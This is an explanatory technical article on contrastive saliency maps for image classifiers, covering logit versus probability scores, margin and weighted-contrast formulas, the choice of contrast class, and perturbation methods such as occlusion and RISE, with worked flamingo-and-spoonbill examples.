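# Contrastive saliency maps for classes a model did not predict, with a focus on perturbation methods

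## Explaining a class the model did not predict

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and gives a score to every class on a fixed list, such as a list of bird species. The class with the highest score is its prediction. A saliency map, usually shown as a coloured overlay, gives each pixel or region of the picture a number for its importance to one of those scores. Researchers draw these maps because most image classifiers are deep neural networks, which have too many parameters for anyone to read directly. They usually draw them for the predicted class. Contrastive saliency maps also cover a class that the model did not predict but that somebody had reason to ask about.

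Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a pink wading bird "flamingo", but the user expected "spoonbill". Some spoonbills are also pink, but they have a flat, spoon-shaped bill and a shorter neck. We call the predicted class, flamingo, P and the alternative class, spoonbill, Q. The literature also calls Q the foil or the contrast class. The user may want to know what in the photograph supports spoonbill, why the model chose flamingo rather than spoonbill, or what would have to change in the photograph for the model to choose spoonbill. People easily confuse these questions, partly because "why not spoonbill?" can mean any of them. But they need different kinds of answer, and a map designed to answer one can mislead the user about another.

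Why-not questions are older than deep learning. MYCIN, an early medical expert system, had an explanation module that let users ask "Why didn't you do X?" (Miller, 2018, *Contrastive Explanation*). Work on such questions for image classifiers is more recent. *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (Abhishek and Kamath, 2022), a survey written in 2020, could review only three contrastive methods, but it covered many that explain the predicted class.

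### Scores, effects and signs

The raw score for one class is its logit. A classifier turns logits into softmax probabilities by exponentiating each of them and dividing by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to one:

probability of class c = exp(logit of c) / sum of exp(logit of k) over all classes k

The softmax total runs over every class, so the probability of spoonbill can fall merely because the logit of heron has risen. The total cancels in the ratio of two probabilities, so the ratio depends only on the difference between the two logits. This difference, the logit of P minus the logit of Q, is called the margin, and it equals the logarithm of the ratio. For example, suppose the only classes are flamingo, spoonbill and heron, with invented logits of 6, 4 and 1. Their probabilities are about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.006. The margin between flamingo and spoonbill is 2, so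 flamingo is about 7.4 times as probable as spoonbill.

Two kinds of method are commonly used to turn scores into a map. A perturbation method changes the input, reruns the model and measures importance by the change in the score. Abhishek and Kamath describe an early version in which researchers covered one patch of the image at a time with a grey square and observed the output. A gradient-based method uses the gradient of the score, which is a list of derivatives, one for each number in the input. Each derivative is the rate at which the score would change if that number changed by a tiny amount. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has more than 150,000 such numbers, and a single backward pass through the network can compute all the derivatives. Perturbation needs no access to the network's parameters, but it needs many runs, and its results hold only for the regions and changes tested.

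The effect of a region on a class is the score with the region present minus the score with the region removed. "Removed" always means that something else stands in its place, such as black, grey or a blur; this is the replacement value. A positive effect means that the region supports the class. A negative effect means that it counts against the class, since the score goes up once the region is gone. The same definition works for a logit, a probability or a margin, and a region's effect on the margin is its effect on the logit of P minus its effect on the logit of Q. Continuing with the invented flamingo, three regions might behave like this:

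| Region | Effect on flamingo logit | Effect on spoonbill logit | Effect on margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pink body | +3.0 | +3.0 | 0 |
| Neck | +1.5 | −0.5 | +2.0 |
| Bill | −0.2 | +1.0 | −1.2 |

A positive gradient at a pixel means that raising the pixel's value slightly would raise the class score. The pixel's current content may still contribute nothing to that score, or even lower it.

The meanings of "positive" and "negative" vary a good deal between papers. *Counterfactual-based Saliency Map*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues, uses "positive" for its map of features that matter to P and "negative" for its map of features that favour Q or other classes. The bill in the table would belong on the negative map, although its effect on spoonbill is positive in the sense fixed above. A "pertinent positive", as Abhishek and Kamath explain the term, is a feature whose presence is minimally sufficient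 for the decision, and a "pertinent negative" is one that must be absent from the image for the decision to hold. Some maps have no sign. One early gradient method takes the absolute value of each derivative, so its map does not show whether a pixel pushes the score up or down.

### What each question calls for

The question "What supports spoonbill?" concerns only the spoonbill logit. The answer is a signed map, which shows positive and negative effects on that logit separately, usually in two colours. In the table, the body gives the most support, the bill gives some, and the neck counts slightly against. The question requires no comparison with flamingo, and a user could ask it about a class that the model ranked four-hundredth. Reading the map as an explanation of why spoonbill lost would be a mistake, because the pink body is the strongest evidence for spoonbill but is equally strong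 evidence for flamingo.

The question "Why flamingo rather than spoonbill?" concerns two scores, so the map that answers it shows how each region affects the margin between them. In this map, the body no longer appears and the neck has the largest effect. The bill has a negative sign because it narrowed the margin.

A contrastive question is about the difference between two cases, and Miller (2017) argues in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* that giving a complete explanation of each case leaves that difference out. Showing the user two ordinary saliency maps, one for each class, has this problem. The user would have to work out the difference by eye, perhaps across two colour scales, and many methods produce nearly the same map for different classes anyway.

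The two birds come from *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* by Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020), who use them the other way round. Their photograph shows a spoonbill, the network classifies it correctly, and flamingo is the contrast. A standard gradient-based map for "Why spoonbill?" highlights the bird's body shape and colour. Their contrastive map for "Why spoonbill, rather than flamingo?" highlights the neck, and they point out that a flamingo's neck is longer and S-shaped. The example shows clearly how the answers can differ, but it is weak evidence about the network. A person who knows birds would also look at the neck, and a map can match that person's judgement without reflecting what the network computed.

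Answering "What would have to change?" requires an altered input and a check that the model assigns it to Q. Wang and colleagues give the example of a bank that turns down a loan. A saliency map might show that income was the main reason, but the applicant would get more from hearing that the bank would have approved the loan at an income of $25,000 instead of $20,000. The change is easy to state for a table of figures, but in an image it may be spread over thousands of pixels and mean little to a viewer.

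The table of effects does not contain such an answer either. Covering the neck ties both logits at 4.5, and covering the body lowers both equally, leaving the margin at 2. Painting in a spoon-shaped bill might well change the prediction, but no region of the original photograph contains one, and a saliency map can only mark regions of the photograph it was given. The map might show where to make the change, but what to put there has to come from another source.

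The question also has more than one possible answer. *Making a Difference*, a paper by the philosopher Peter Lipton about explanation in general, separates counterfactuals that run forward, from a different cause to a different effect, from those that run backward. We can be fairly sure that Johnson would not have won the race if he had never trained, but it is much harder to say what would have been different beforehand if he had not won. Masking a region and rerunning the model answers a forward question and gives a definite result, whereas asking what the image would have been like if the model had chosen spoonbill is a backward question that countless different images would satisfy. Methods that answer it therefore need a rule for picking one, typically the smallest change that works, and the answer depends on how the method measures "small".

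### Why shared evidence is no answer

Lipton mainly studied the "rather than" question. His 1990 essay, also titled *Contrastive Explanation*, starts from the view that explaining an event means giving its cause. But any event has many causes, and the contrast helps to select among them. His Difference Condition requires an explanation of why P rather than Q to cite a cause of P and, in the words Miller quotes, "the absence of a corresponding event in the history of not-Q".

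An example that Lipton took from the philosopher David Lewis shows why the second half is needed. Lewis went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford, and he explained this by saying that Monash had invited him. Lipton replies that this explanation works only if Oxford had not invited him. If both universities had invited him, the Monash invitation would still have been a cause of his going there, but it would not explain why he went there rather than to Oxford.

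Pink plumage raises the flamingo and spoonbill logits by the same amount, so it has no effect on the margin between them. It belongs in a full account of why the model predicted flamingo, but it doesn't explain why flamingo scored higher than spoonbill. Miller gives a similar example with an image of a crow. Beak, feathers, wings and feet are a good answer to "why crow?" but a poor answer to "why crow instead of magpie?", since a magpie has all of them. A good answer to the second question mentions the magpie's white colouring, which the crow lacks.

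A feature can explain a classifier's preference between two classes to a greater or lesser degree, while most of the philosophical examples are all-or-nothing. If the body had raised the flamingo score by 3.0 and the spoonbill score by 2.9, it would be a strong reason for either class alone but a weak reason for preferring flamingo to spoonbill. In the limiting case, according to the philosopher Sober, a hypothesis cannot explain why E rather than A is true if it makes E no more probable than A.

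Lipton also leaves open what an explanation should contain when there are several differences and some of them work against each other. This is the usual situation in an image, where the neck may favour flamingo while the bill favours spoonbill. A signed map can show both differences, but it does not show which of them counts as an explanation. He also observes that the ideal experiment would compare an instance with itself, such as the same patient with and without the disease. Medical researchers have to compare different patients, but a classifier can be run on the same photograph before and after a single region is changed, which comes much closer to the ideal. The comparison is still not perfectly clean, because the model can also respond to the grey patch that replaces the neck.

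Miller brought these ideas into AI research through a survey of more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. A main finding is that people ask for explanations when something surprises them, and want to know why it happened instead of the outcome they had expected. He takes the words "fact" and "foil" for P and Q from Lipton. He also warns against confusing the foil with the counterfactual of causal analysis. The foil is a different outcome, whereas the causal counterfactual is a situation in which the supposed cause is missing. In a perturbation method, spoonbill is the foil and the photograph with the bird's neck masked is the causal counterfactual.

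Miller's evidence is about people, so it is a good reason to let users name the class they had in mind, but it does not show whether any particular map describes the model correctly. Philosophers also disagree about whether every explanation is contrastive. According to Shan, in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, some hold that all scientific explanations must be contrastive, others hold that none genuinely is, and there is a case for treating the dispute as merely linguistic. Drawing saliency maps does not require settling this dispute, and the question "What supports spoonbill?" makes sense without any reference to flamingo.

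### Contrasts within one image and between two

"Rather than" is also ambiguous about what is being compared. In *Symposium on explanations and social ontology 3*, the philosophers of science Erik Weber and Jeroen Van Bouwel (2002) divide contrasts about social facts into contrasts within one object (P-contrasts), between objects (O-contrasts) and in one object over time (T-contrasts). The "P" does not refer to the predicted class. For a classifier, a P-contrast is "why is this photograph classified as flamingo rather than spoonbill?" and an O-contrast is "why is this photograph classified as flamingo while that one is classified as spoonbill?"

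A question about two photographs compares two real cases. *Causation, Unification, and the Adequacy of Explanations of Facts* (Weber and Van Bouwel, 2009) illustrates such a comparison with two fictional neighbouring cities that have always had cholera outbreaks together after heavy rain. One year, heavy rain falls on both, but only one has an outbreak. The rain is a cause of the outbreak, but it cannot explain the difference because it fell on both cities. The difference is that the healthy city had just finished building sewers. Weber and Van Bouwel add that people often ask such questions because they want to bring about the better outcome, and the answer must then name a difference somebody can act on. The answer to a question asked out of surprise need not do so. Similarly, one user may wonder why the model did not predict spoonbill, while another needs to know what would make it do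 so.

Most contrastive saliency maps deal with a single image and two classes. Wang and colleagues are among those who also explain pairs of images, such as a photograph and a copy with small, deliberate changes that cause the model to misclassify it. They explain separately why the first image is P rather than Q and why the second is Q rather than P.

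## Choosing the alternative class and the score to explain

A map for the alternative class Q can explain Q's logit, Q's probability or the margin between Q and the predicted class P. All three scores come from the same model run, but a region can be positive on the map for one score and negative on the map for another. Anyone who draws or reads such a map therefore needs to know both the class chosen as Q and the score being explained.

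### Three scores for one image

In an invented example, a classifier has three classes, P, Q and R, and an image has three regions, a, b and c. Region a adds 2 to P's logit and 1 to Q's. Region b adds 1 to P's logit and subtracts 0.5 from Q's. Region c adds nothing to P's logit and 1.5 to Q's. R's logit is always 0. The full image has logits of 3, 2 and 0 for P, Q and R, which give probabilities of about 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035.

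Removing region a leaves logits of 1, 1 and 0. Q's logit falls by 1, but its probability rises from about 0.26 to 0.42 because P's logit falls by 2. The table gives the effect of removing each of the three regions.

| Region | Logits of P, Q, R without it | Effect on P's logit | Effect on Q's logit | Effect on margin | Effect on P's probability | Effect on Q's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
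| a | 1, 1, 0 | +2 | +1 | +1 | +0.28 | −0.16 |
| b | 2, 2.5, 0 | +1 | −0.5 | +1.5 | +0.35 | −0.33 |
| c | 3, 0.5, 0 | 0 | +1.5 | −1.5 | −0.18 | +0.19 |

Region a supports Q on the logit map but counts against Q on the probability map. Both maps are correct, because the region raises Q's logit but raises P's logit more. Region c has no effect on P's logit but lowers P's probability by raising Q's logit.

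*Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) found the same kind of difference in a real network. They replaced patches of photographs and drew maps for the three top-scoring classes, once from the logits and once from the probabilities. The top three classes for a photograph of an elephant were all kinds of elephant. The logit maps looked similar because much the same features identify each kind. The probability maps looked quite different, and the ears were the crucial difference.

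Another map from Zintgraf and colleagues explains why a network predicted "cockatoo", and it marks parts of the bird's body as evidence against that class. They think the network most likely treats those parts as evidence for the runner-up, white wolf. They may well be right, but the cockatoo map alone cannot confirm it, because those parts might lower the cockatoo logit, raise the white wolf logit, or do both. Distinguishing these cases would require separate maps of the two logits.

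### Log-odds and the softmax derivative

Write z(c) for the logit of class c and p(c) for its probability. The margin is also called the log-odds of P against Q:

log[p(P) / p(Q)] = log[exp(z(P)) / exp(z(Q))] = z(P) − z(Q)

In the example, the margin is 1, so P is about 2.7 times as probable as Q. Removing region b lowers the margin to −0.5, which makes Q more probable than P.

Some two-class classifiers have a single output, which a sigmoid function converts into the probability of one class. *Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) proves for linear models that this output corresponds to the difference, or margin, between the two logits of a softmax classifier. A map of the single output is therefore already a map of the margin. When a classifier has two softmax outputs, a map of either logit alone is not enough to explain the classification.

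Q's probability depends on every logit. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

log p(Q) = z(Q) − log(sum of exp(z(k)) over all classes k)

If z(Q) rises slightly, the first term rises at a rate of 1 and the second at a rate of p(Q). If the logit of another class k rises, only the second term changes, at a rate of p(k). Multiplying by p(Q) converts these rates for log p(Q) into rates for p(Q) itself:

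∂p(Q)/∂z(Q) = p(Q) × (1 − p(Q))

∂p(Q)/∂z(k) = −p(Q) × p(k), for every other class k

In the example, the derivative of Q's probability is about 0.192 with respect to Q's own logit, −0.183 with respect to P's and −0.009 with respect to R's. Lowering P's logit a little helps Q almost as much as raising Q's logit by the same amount. To get from logits to pixels, let ∇z(k) be the gradient of class k's logit with respect to the input. The chain rule then gives

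∇p(Q) = p(Q) × [∇z(Q) − sum over all classes k of p(k) × ∇z(k)]

The sum is an average over the classes, weighted by their probabilities. Brightening a pixel raises Q's probability only if it raises Q's logit by more than this average.

The probability maps of two dominant classes are near mirror images because probabilities add up to one. If P and Q share almost all of the probability both before and after a change, any gain for Q comes with a nearly equal loss for P. Regions b and c roughly follow this pattern, with effects of +0.35 and −0.33 for b, and −0.18 and +0.19 for c. Region a fits less well, at +0.28 and −0.16, because removing it raises R's probability from 0.035 to 0.155. A large mask can substantially raise the probability of a class that had very little in the original image. A gradient describes only tiny changes, and the gradient of R's probability includes the small factor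 p(R), so the mirror effect is usually stronger in gradient maps.

Wang and Wang noticed that their maps for the two top classes looked complementary, and they also attributed this to the dominance of those classes. A user who sees both maps learns little from the second. The two logit maps contain more information because a region can support both classes or neither.

### What a single logit leaves open

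There is also an argument against explaining a single logit at all. Suppose that region c, besides its other effects, added 3 to the logit of every class. The full image would have logits of 6, 5 and 3 instead of 3, 2 and 0. The probabilities would stay the same for this and every other combination of regions, so nobody could distinguish the two models by their probabilities. But the effect of c on P's logit would be +3 instead of 0, making c the most important region for P, while its effect on the margin would still be −1.5.

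This is Wang and Wang's argument, applied to the three regions. They make it for a linear classifier, where each feature has one weight per class. Adding the same amount to a feature's weight for every class changes its attribution for each single class but not the prediction. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) extends the argument to deep networks. Two training runs could produce networks with the same probabilities and probability gradients around a given image but very different logit gradients.

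The problem in both versions of the argument is possible in principle, but the way networks are trained gives some reason to expect it to be smaller in practice. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, the derivative of the loss with respect to a class's logit is the class's probability minus its target value. These derivatives sum to zero across classes, so plain gradient descent never changes the average of the final layer's weights across classes. Any shared term that enters through this average comes from the random initial weights, and weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks it.

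A logit of zero has no special meaning for the classification. A logit map for spoonbill shows only which regions raise the spoonbill score, and the same regions may raise every other class's score too.

### Mean, max and weighted contrast

The standard remedy is to subtract what a region does for other classes. Let A(t) be the attribution that some method gives a region for the logit of the target class t, and let C be the number of classes. Three versions are in use:

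- Mean contrast: A(t) − [1/(C − 1)] × sum over s ≠ t of A(s)
- Max contrast: A(t) − A(s*), where s* is the class other than t with the highest logit
- Weighted contrast: A(t) − sum over s ≠ t of w(s) × A(s), where w(s) = exp(z(s)) / sum over k ≠ t of exp(z(k))

Wang and Wang proposed the weighted version. They trace mean contrast to *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (Gu, Yang and Tresp, 2018) and max contrast to research on pertinent negatives. Gu, Yang and Tresp started from a method that had produced the same map for "zebra" and "African elephant" on a photograph with both animals. In all three formulas the weights on the other classes sum to one, so a term that is the same for every class cancels.

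When the attributions are gradients, weighted contrast is proportional to the gradient of the target's probability. To prove this, divide the top and bottom of w(s) by the softmax total, which gives w(s) = p(s) / (1 − p(t)). Then take the formula for ∇p, with t in place of Q, and separate t's own term from the sum:

∇p(t) = p(t) × [(1 − p(t)) × ∇z(t) − sum over s ≠ t of p(s) × ∇z(s)]

= p(t) × (1 − p(t)) × [∇z(t) − sum over s ≠ t of w(s) × ∇z(s)]

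The last bracket is the weighted contrast. The factor in front of it is positive and the same for every pixel, so the two maps have the same signs and pixel ranking. A program can therefore compute weighted contrast with one backward pass from p(t), instead of one for each class.

The bracket is also the gradient of log[p(t) / (1 − p(t))], the log-odds of t against all other classes together. Zintgraf and colleagues use the same log-odds, in base 2, to measure the effect of replacing a patch. Weighted contrast therefore explains the same score as their perturbation method, but through tiny changes rather than large ones.

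For Q in the three-region example, the four choices give these attributions:

| Region | Q's logit alone | Mean contrast | Max contrast | Weighted contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | +1 | 0 | −1 | −0.91 |
| b | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −1.45 |
| c | +1.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 |

Region a goes from supporting Q to being neutral to counting against it. Mean contrast gives R as much influence as P, although R has a probability of only 0.035. With 200 bird species, each rival gets a weight of 1/199. Wang and Wang found that their mean-contrast maps were almost the same as ordinary maps from Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method that computes a coarse map from a late layer of the network. This is expected if trained logits have only a small shared term, because mean contrast removes little besides that term.

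Max contrast gives exactly opposite maps for the top two classes, because each is the other's highest-scoring alternative. Wang and Wang consider this a weakness. In one of their photographs, the bird's head supports both the top class, groove-billed ani, and the third class, shiny cowbird. Weighted contrast shows that the head supports the cowbird more, but max contrast does not.

Wang and Wang's objection is sound if the user wants to know why the model preferred one class to all the others, but not if the question is "why P rather than Q?" A region that favours P over Q by some amount disfavours Q against P by the same amount, so the two maps should be exact opposites. For this question, the margin is a better score than weighted contrast, even though weighted contrast did better in their own tests.

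The proof also applies only to gradients. Multiplying the weighted contrasts for Q by p(Q) × (1 − p(Q)), which is about 0.192, gives −0.17, −0.28 and +0.29 as estimates of the regions' effects on Q's probability. The actual effects of removing the regions are −0.16, −0.33 and +0.19. Region c has the largest estimated effect, but removing b changes the probability most. Removing c can lower Q's probability by at most 0.26, because it starts at 0.26 and cannot fall below zero.

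When p(t) is close to 0 or 1, the factor p(t) × (1 − p(t)) is almost zero, and so is every value in the gradient. Perturbation maps have a related problem when the alternative class is unlikely. If Q has a probability of 0.0001 and removing a region multiplies its odds by seven, the probability rises by less than 0.001, which would be invisible on a colour scale shared with P. The log-odds and the margin do not have this problem.

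### Which score existing tools explain

According to Wang and Wang, most perturbation methods explain probabilities, while most gradient-based methods explain logits. Researchers rarely mention this difference. The main exception among gradient methods is integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Its inventors designed it for probabilities, but PyTorch classifiers usually output logits and leave the softmax to a later step, so users of explanation packages such as Captum and TorchRay often apply it to logits.

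Lerma and Lucas found the opposite discrepancy with Grad-CAM. Its inventors specified logits, but some implementations use probabilities. A disagreement between a perturbation map and a gradient map may therefore come from the choice of score rather than from how the methods work. To compare the methods fairly, a researcher has to check the code and use the same score for both.

Studies disagree on whether probabilities or logits work better. Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities, partly because the training loss for a correctly labelled image depends only on the probability of the right class, while its gradient involves all the logits. They suggest logits for methods like Grad-CAM, whose gradients can vanish when the network is very confident. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports nearly the reverse, with Grad-CAM-type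 methods performing better on probabilities and methods that integrate gradients performing better on logits.

Lerma and Lucas also tried the logarithm of the probability, and in most cases saw little change from the plain probability. For Grad-CAM, this is because the gradient of log p(Q) is the gradient of p(Q) divided by p(Q). Since p(Q) is a single number for the whole image, the two maps are the same after rescaling. When a method uses a path of images, p(Q) varies along the path, and the choice makes a visible difference.

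Logit maps are better at locating objects, according to both the backdoor benchmark and Wang and Wang. This helps when the user wants to find the object. It matters less for a contrast, because P and Q may be two possible labels for the same object, and the evidence that separates them may cover only a small part of it.

### Which class to use as Q

After choosing the score, a researcher must also choose the alternative class. In *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2023) found that earlier researchers had used all other classes together, any other class, the second-ranked class, a class chosen by the user, or the class predicted by a smaller model.

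The runner-up is a good default because it needs no input from the user. Wang and Wang defend it with an example from a food dataset, arguing that people want to know why the model chose apple pie over bread pudding, but few would ask why it did not choose Greek salad. In a perturbation method, the program has to choose the runner-up from the original image and keep it for every perturbed copy. If it chose again after each change, the score could switch from one class to another while the map was being computed.

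Letting the user choose the class fits Miller's finding that people ask about an outcome they had expected, but the user may choose a class that the model scored very low. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 classes, so every prediction has 999 possible contrasts, and Prabhushankar and colleagues found that most of them produce the same map. If the user asks "why bull mastiff, rather than golf ball?", the map highlights the dog's face, as an ordinary map for bull mastiff would. An arbitrary Q adds little, because almost everything that supports P also separates it from Q.

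Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, tests saliency maps with a very unlikely class. The photograph shows a tiger cat and a boxer dog, and the target is yellow lady's slipper, an orchid that the network ranked last. Cai argues that a good map for the orchid should not focus on either animal. This is reasonable if the map is supposed to show support for the orchid. But on a map of the margin between tiger cat and orchid, the cat should have a large effect, because it is a main reason the network scored tiger cat higher.

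Researchers must also choose a pair of classes when they test whether a method's maps differ between classes. *Unifying VXAI*, a 2025 review of evaluation methods, lists tests that compare the most likely class with the least likely one, and the predicted class with a random one. Passing these tests does not show that the method can distinguish two closely competing classes.

### Clusters of confusable classes

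The runner-up class is a poor alternative when an image contains several objects. In one of Xie and colleagues' examples, ResNet50 classifies a photograph of a cello and a guitar, giving cello a probability of 0.839, acoustic guitar 0.081, banjo 0.036, violin 0.021 and electric guitar 0.008. The runner-up, acoustic guitar, is a label for the other instrument, so contrasting it with cello mostly shows where each instrument is. Violin ranks only fourth, but it is the alternative label for the cello itself.

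Contrastive whole-output explanation (CWOX) groups competing classes into clusters before contrasting them. It first runs the classifier on the training images and records the top classes for each. It treats each list of classes as a short document and applies an algorithm that finds words that often occur together, so classes that often appear in the same lists end up in the same cluster. The clusters form a tree in which screwdriver and syringe are close together, although they are far apart in WordNet, the word hierarchy behind ImageNet's labels.

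For a new image, CWOX takes the few most probable classes and divides them into these clusters. In the example they are {cello, violin} and {acoustic guitar, banjo, electric guitar}. A cluster has a probability and a logit of its own:

p(cluster) = sum of p(c) over its classes

z(cluster) = log(sum of exp(z(c)) over its classes)

With this definition, the difference between two cluster logits is again the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the margin works for clusters as it does for single classes. If one cluster contains only the target and the other contains every remaining class, the margin becomes the log-odds on which weighted contrast is based.

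CWOX then draws maps in two stages. First, it subtracts the map for the other clusters from the map for one cluster and sets negative values to zero, which shows where the evidence for that cluster lies. Then, within that area, it subtracts the map for the other classes in the cluster from the map for each class. In the photograph, the bottom of the instrument's body supports cello over violin, while the middle of the strings supports violin.

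Subtracting two maps gives a map of the margin only if the underlying method treats scores additively. Removing a region and measuring the change in a logit meets this condition. Standard Grad-CAM does not, because it sets negative values to zero before the subtraction. For region b, this would change the effect on Q from −0.5 to 0, and the difference between P and Q would be 1 instead of 1.5.

Xie and colleagues tested CWOX on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They deleted pixels from most to least important and tracked the probability of the target multiplied by one minus the probability of the rest of its cluster. If a map is faithful, this product should fall quickly. With ResNet50 and Grad-CAM, the average area under the curve was 0.00754 for separate maps of each class, 0.00719 for maps that contrasted each class with all other top classes at once, and 0.00578 for the two-stage maps. The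 two-stage maps had an advantage, though, because the test used the same clusters that CWOX had used to make them.

Xie and colleagues also asked 60 postgraduates and 60 first-year undergraduates to match two maps with two class names. With separate maps, the postgraduates were right 45 per cent of the time and the undergraduates 40 per cent, no better than guessing. With CWOX, the figures were 83 and 75 per cent. Participants had a practice phase in which they guessed the match and then saw the right answer, according to the paper's supplementary material. The study shows that people can learn to tell the contrastive maps apart. It is weaker evidence that the clusters help, because it left out the one-stage maps made by the same subtraction.

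Some CWOX clusters contain labels for different objects rather than competing labels for the same object. For example, CWOX groups computer keyboards and mice because they often appear in the same photograph, so its second stage again mainly separates two objects.

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, suspect that relying on such clusters makes CWOX brittle. Their contrast set consists of the classes that the model most often confuses with the target. They find these from the model's confusion matrix, a table of how often it mistakes each class for each other class on held-out images. This is simpler, but the set is the same for every image with that target, whereas CWOX considers only classes that the model ranked highly for the particular image.

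## Masking parts of the input and measuring each class's score

After choosing the class and the score, a researcher using a perturbation method must also decide which parts of the image to hide together and how to reduce the results to one number per region. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 methods by three choices: how the method removes a feature, which output of the model it examines, and how it summarises each feature's influence. For images, occlusion, RISE and LIME differ mainly in how they summarise influence.

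### Hiding one patch at a time

In occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced in 2013, a program slides a square across the image. At each position it replaces the pixels under the square with a fixed value, runs the classifier and subtracts the new score from the original one.

Where squares overlap, the program can give each pixel the average effect of the squares that cover it. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) compares its own method with occlusion, using a square of 64 by 64 pixels moved in steps of 8 pixels. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, this takes 441 runs.

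The three-region example from the previous section needs only four runs, one with the full image and one with each region masked in turn. The effects of a, b and c on Q's logit are +1, −0.5 and +1.5. Each run returns the logits of all the classes, so the same four runs also give the maps for P and R.

The classifier may respond to the square itself as well as to the loss of what was under it. Prediction difference analysis, the method of Zintgraf and colleagues, tries to reduce this problem by filling the patch with plausible content. For each patch of 10 by 10 pixels, it draws several possible fillings from a Gaussian distribution that depends on the surrounding 14 by 14 pixels. It averages the class probability over the fillings and records the change in log-odds. Each pixel's score is the average change over all the patches that contain it. When Zintgraf and colleagues used fillings that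 ignored the surroundings, the maps marked some pixels as important even though their neighbours made them easy to predict.

Prediction difference analysis was an early method for showing evidence for a class (in red) and against it (in blue) in one picture. One example in *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016), an earlier paper on the method, compares two networks on the same image of a penguin. The penguin's head was evidence for the class in one network and against it in the other.

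The method is slow. A 10-by-10 patch has 46,225 possible positions in a 224-by-224 image, and each position needs several runs. According to *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results* (2018), a single map can take more than an hour with some large models. The same paper points out that the fillings depend only on nearby pixels, although the same patch can mean different things in different scenes.

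### Random masks

RISE, short for Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation, hides many parts of the image at once. It works as follows:

1. Make a grid of 7 by 7 cells and switch each cell on with a probability of 0.5.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels, blending smoothly between neighbouring cells, and cut out a piece of 224 by 224 pixels at a random position. The result is a mask with values between 0 (hidden) and 1 (fully visible).
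3. Multiply the image by the mask, run the classifier and record the score of every class.
4. Repeat with new random masks. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for the network VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50.
5. For the class in question, multiply each mask by the score that the class received with it. Add up the weighted masks and divide by the number of masks times the average mask value.

For a pixel x and N masks, the last step is

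RISE value of x = [sum over all masks i of score(i) × mask(i, x)] / (N × 0.5)

RISE weights each run's score for a pixel by how visible the pixel is under that run's mask. With enough masks, the pixel's RISE value is therefore the mean score when the pixel is visible.

Petsiuk and colleagues started from a coarse grid for two reasons. Hiding pixels independently can change the score sharply in ways that have little to do with the image's content. It also allows 2⁵⁰¹⁷⁶ masks, compared with 2⁴⁹ for the grid, and a random sample covers the smaller set much better.

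One set of runs is enough for every class. After 8,000 runs of a classifier with 1,000 classes, the program has 8,000 scores for each class, and it can draw a map for any class by weighting the same masks with that class's scores. A user who has seen the map for flamingo can then get one for spoonbill without any new runs.

Petsiuk and colleagues used this method to investigate mistakes. ResNet50 found a cow in a photograph of several sheep, and the map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. They suggest that the training data may have contained few black sheep. In a photograph of two birds, the network gave "bird" a probability of 100 per cent and "person" 39 per cent, and the map for "person" mostly highlighted the bird on the left. These probabilities add up to more than 100 per cent, so the network must have scored the classes separately rather than with a softmax. The "person" map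 therefore shows what supported that class, without the competition between classes that makes softmax maps hard to read.

RISE also did better than occlusion and LIME when Petsiuk and colleagues deleted pixels in order of importance and tracked the class probability. But on ImageNet they ran this test only for the highest-scoring class, so we learn little from the result about maps for an alternative class.

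### Restoring the signs

RISE values have no natural zero, and this matters a good deal when the map is supposed to show evidence against a class. In the three-region example, suppose that each region is visible half the time, independently of the others, and that the score is the logit. There are eight equally likely masks:

| Visible regions | P's logit | Q's logit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
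| a | 2 | 1 |
| b | 1 | −0.5 |
| c | 0 | 1.5 |
| a and b | 3 | 0.5 |
| a and c | 2 | 2.5 |
| b and c | 1 | 1 |
| a, b and c | 3 | 2 |

Region b is visible in four of the masks, which have Q logits of −0.5, 0.5, 1 and 2. RISE's value for b is their mean, 0.75. The values for a and c are 1.5 and 1.75. The value for b is positive even though b lowers the Q logit, because a and c are each visible in half of the masks that show b and together add 1.25 to the logit on average.

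Centring corrects this by subtracting each class's mean score over all the masks. Q's mean logit is 1, and P's is 1.5.

| Region | RISE value for P | RISE value for Q | P after centring | Q after centring | Margin after centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2.5 | 1.5 | +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| b | 2 | 0.75 | +0.5 | −0.25 | +0.75 |
| c | 1.5 | 1.75 | 0 | +0.75 | −0.75 |

The signs are now right, and each value is half the effect that occlusion found. To see why, let V be the mean score when a region is visible, H the mean score when it is hidden, and p the probability that it is visible. The overall mean is pV + (1 − p)H, and so

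V − overall mean = (1 − p) × (V − H)

The centred value is positive exactly when showing the region raises the score on average. It equals (1 − p)(V − H), which is half of V − H when p = 0.5. Centred maps made with different visible shares are therefore on the same scale only after each is divided by its own 1 − p.

As Covert and colleagues point out, V − H at p = 0.5 is the Banzhaf value, which game theorists used to measure a player's influence in a voting game before saliency maps existed. RISE computes only V and ignores the masks that hide the region. This does not affect how the regions rank, because subtracting the same number from every region's score leaves their order unchanged. But with V alone, the user cannot tell weak support for Q from evidence against it.

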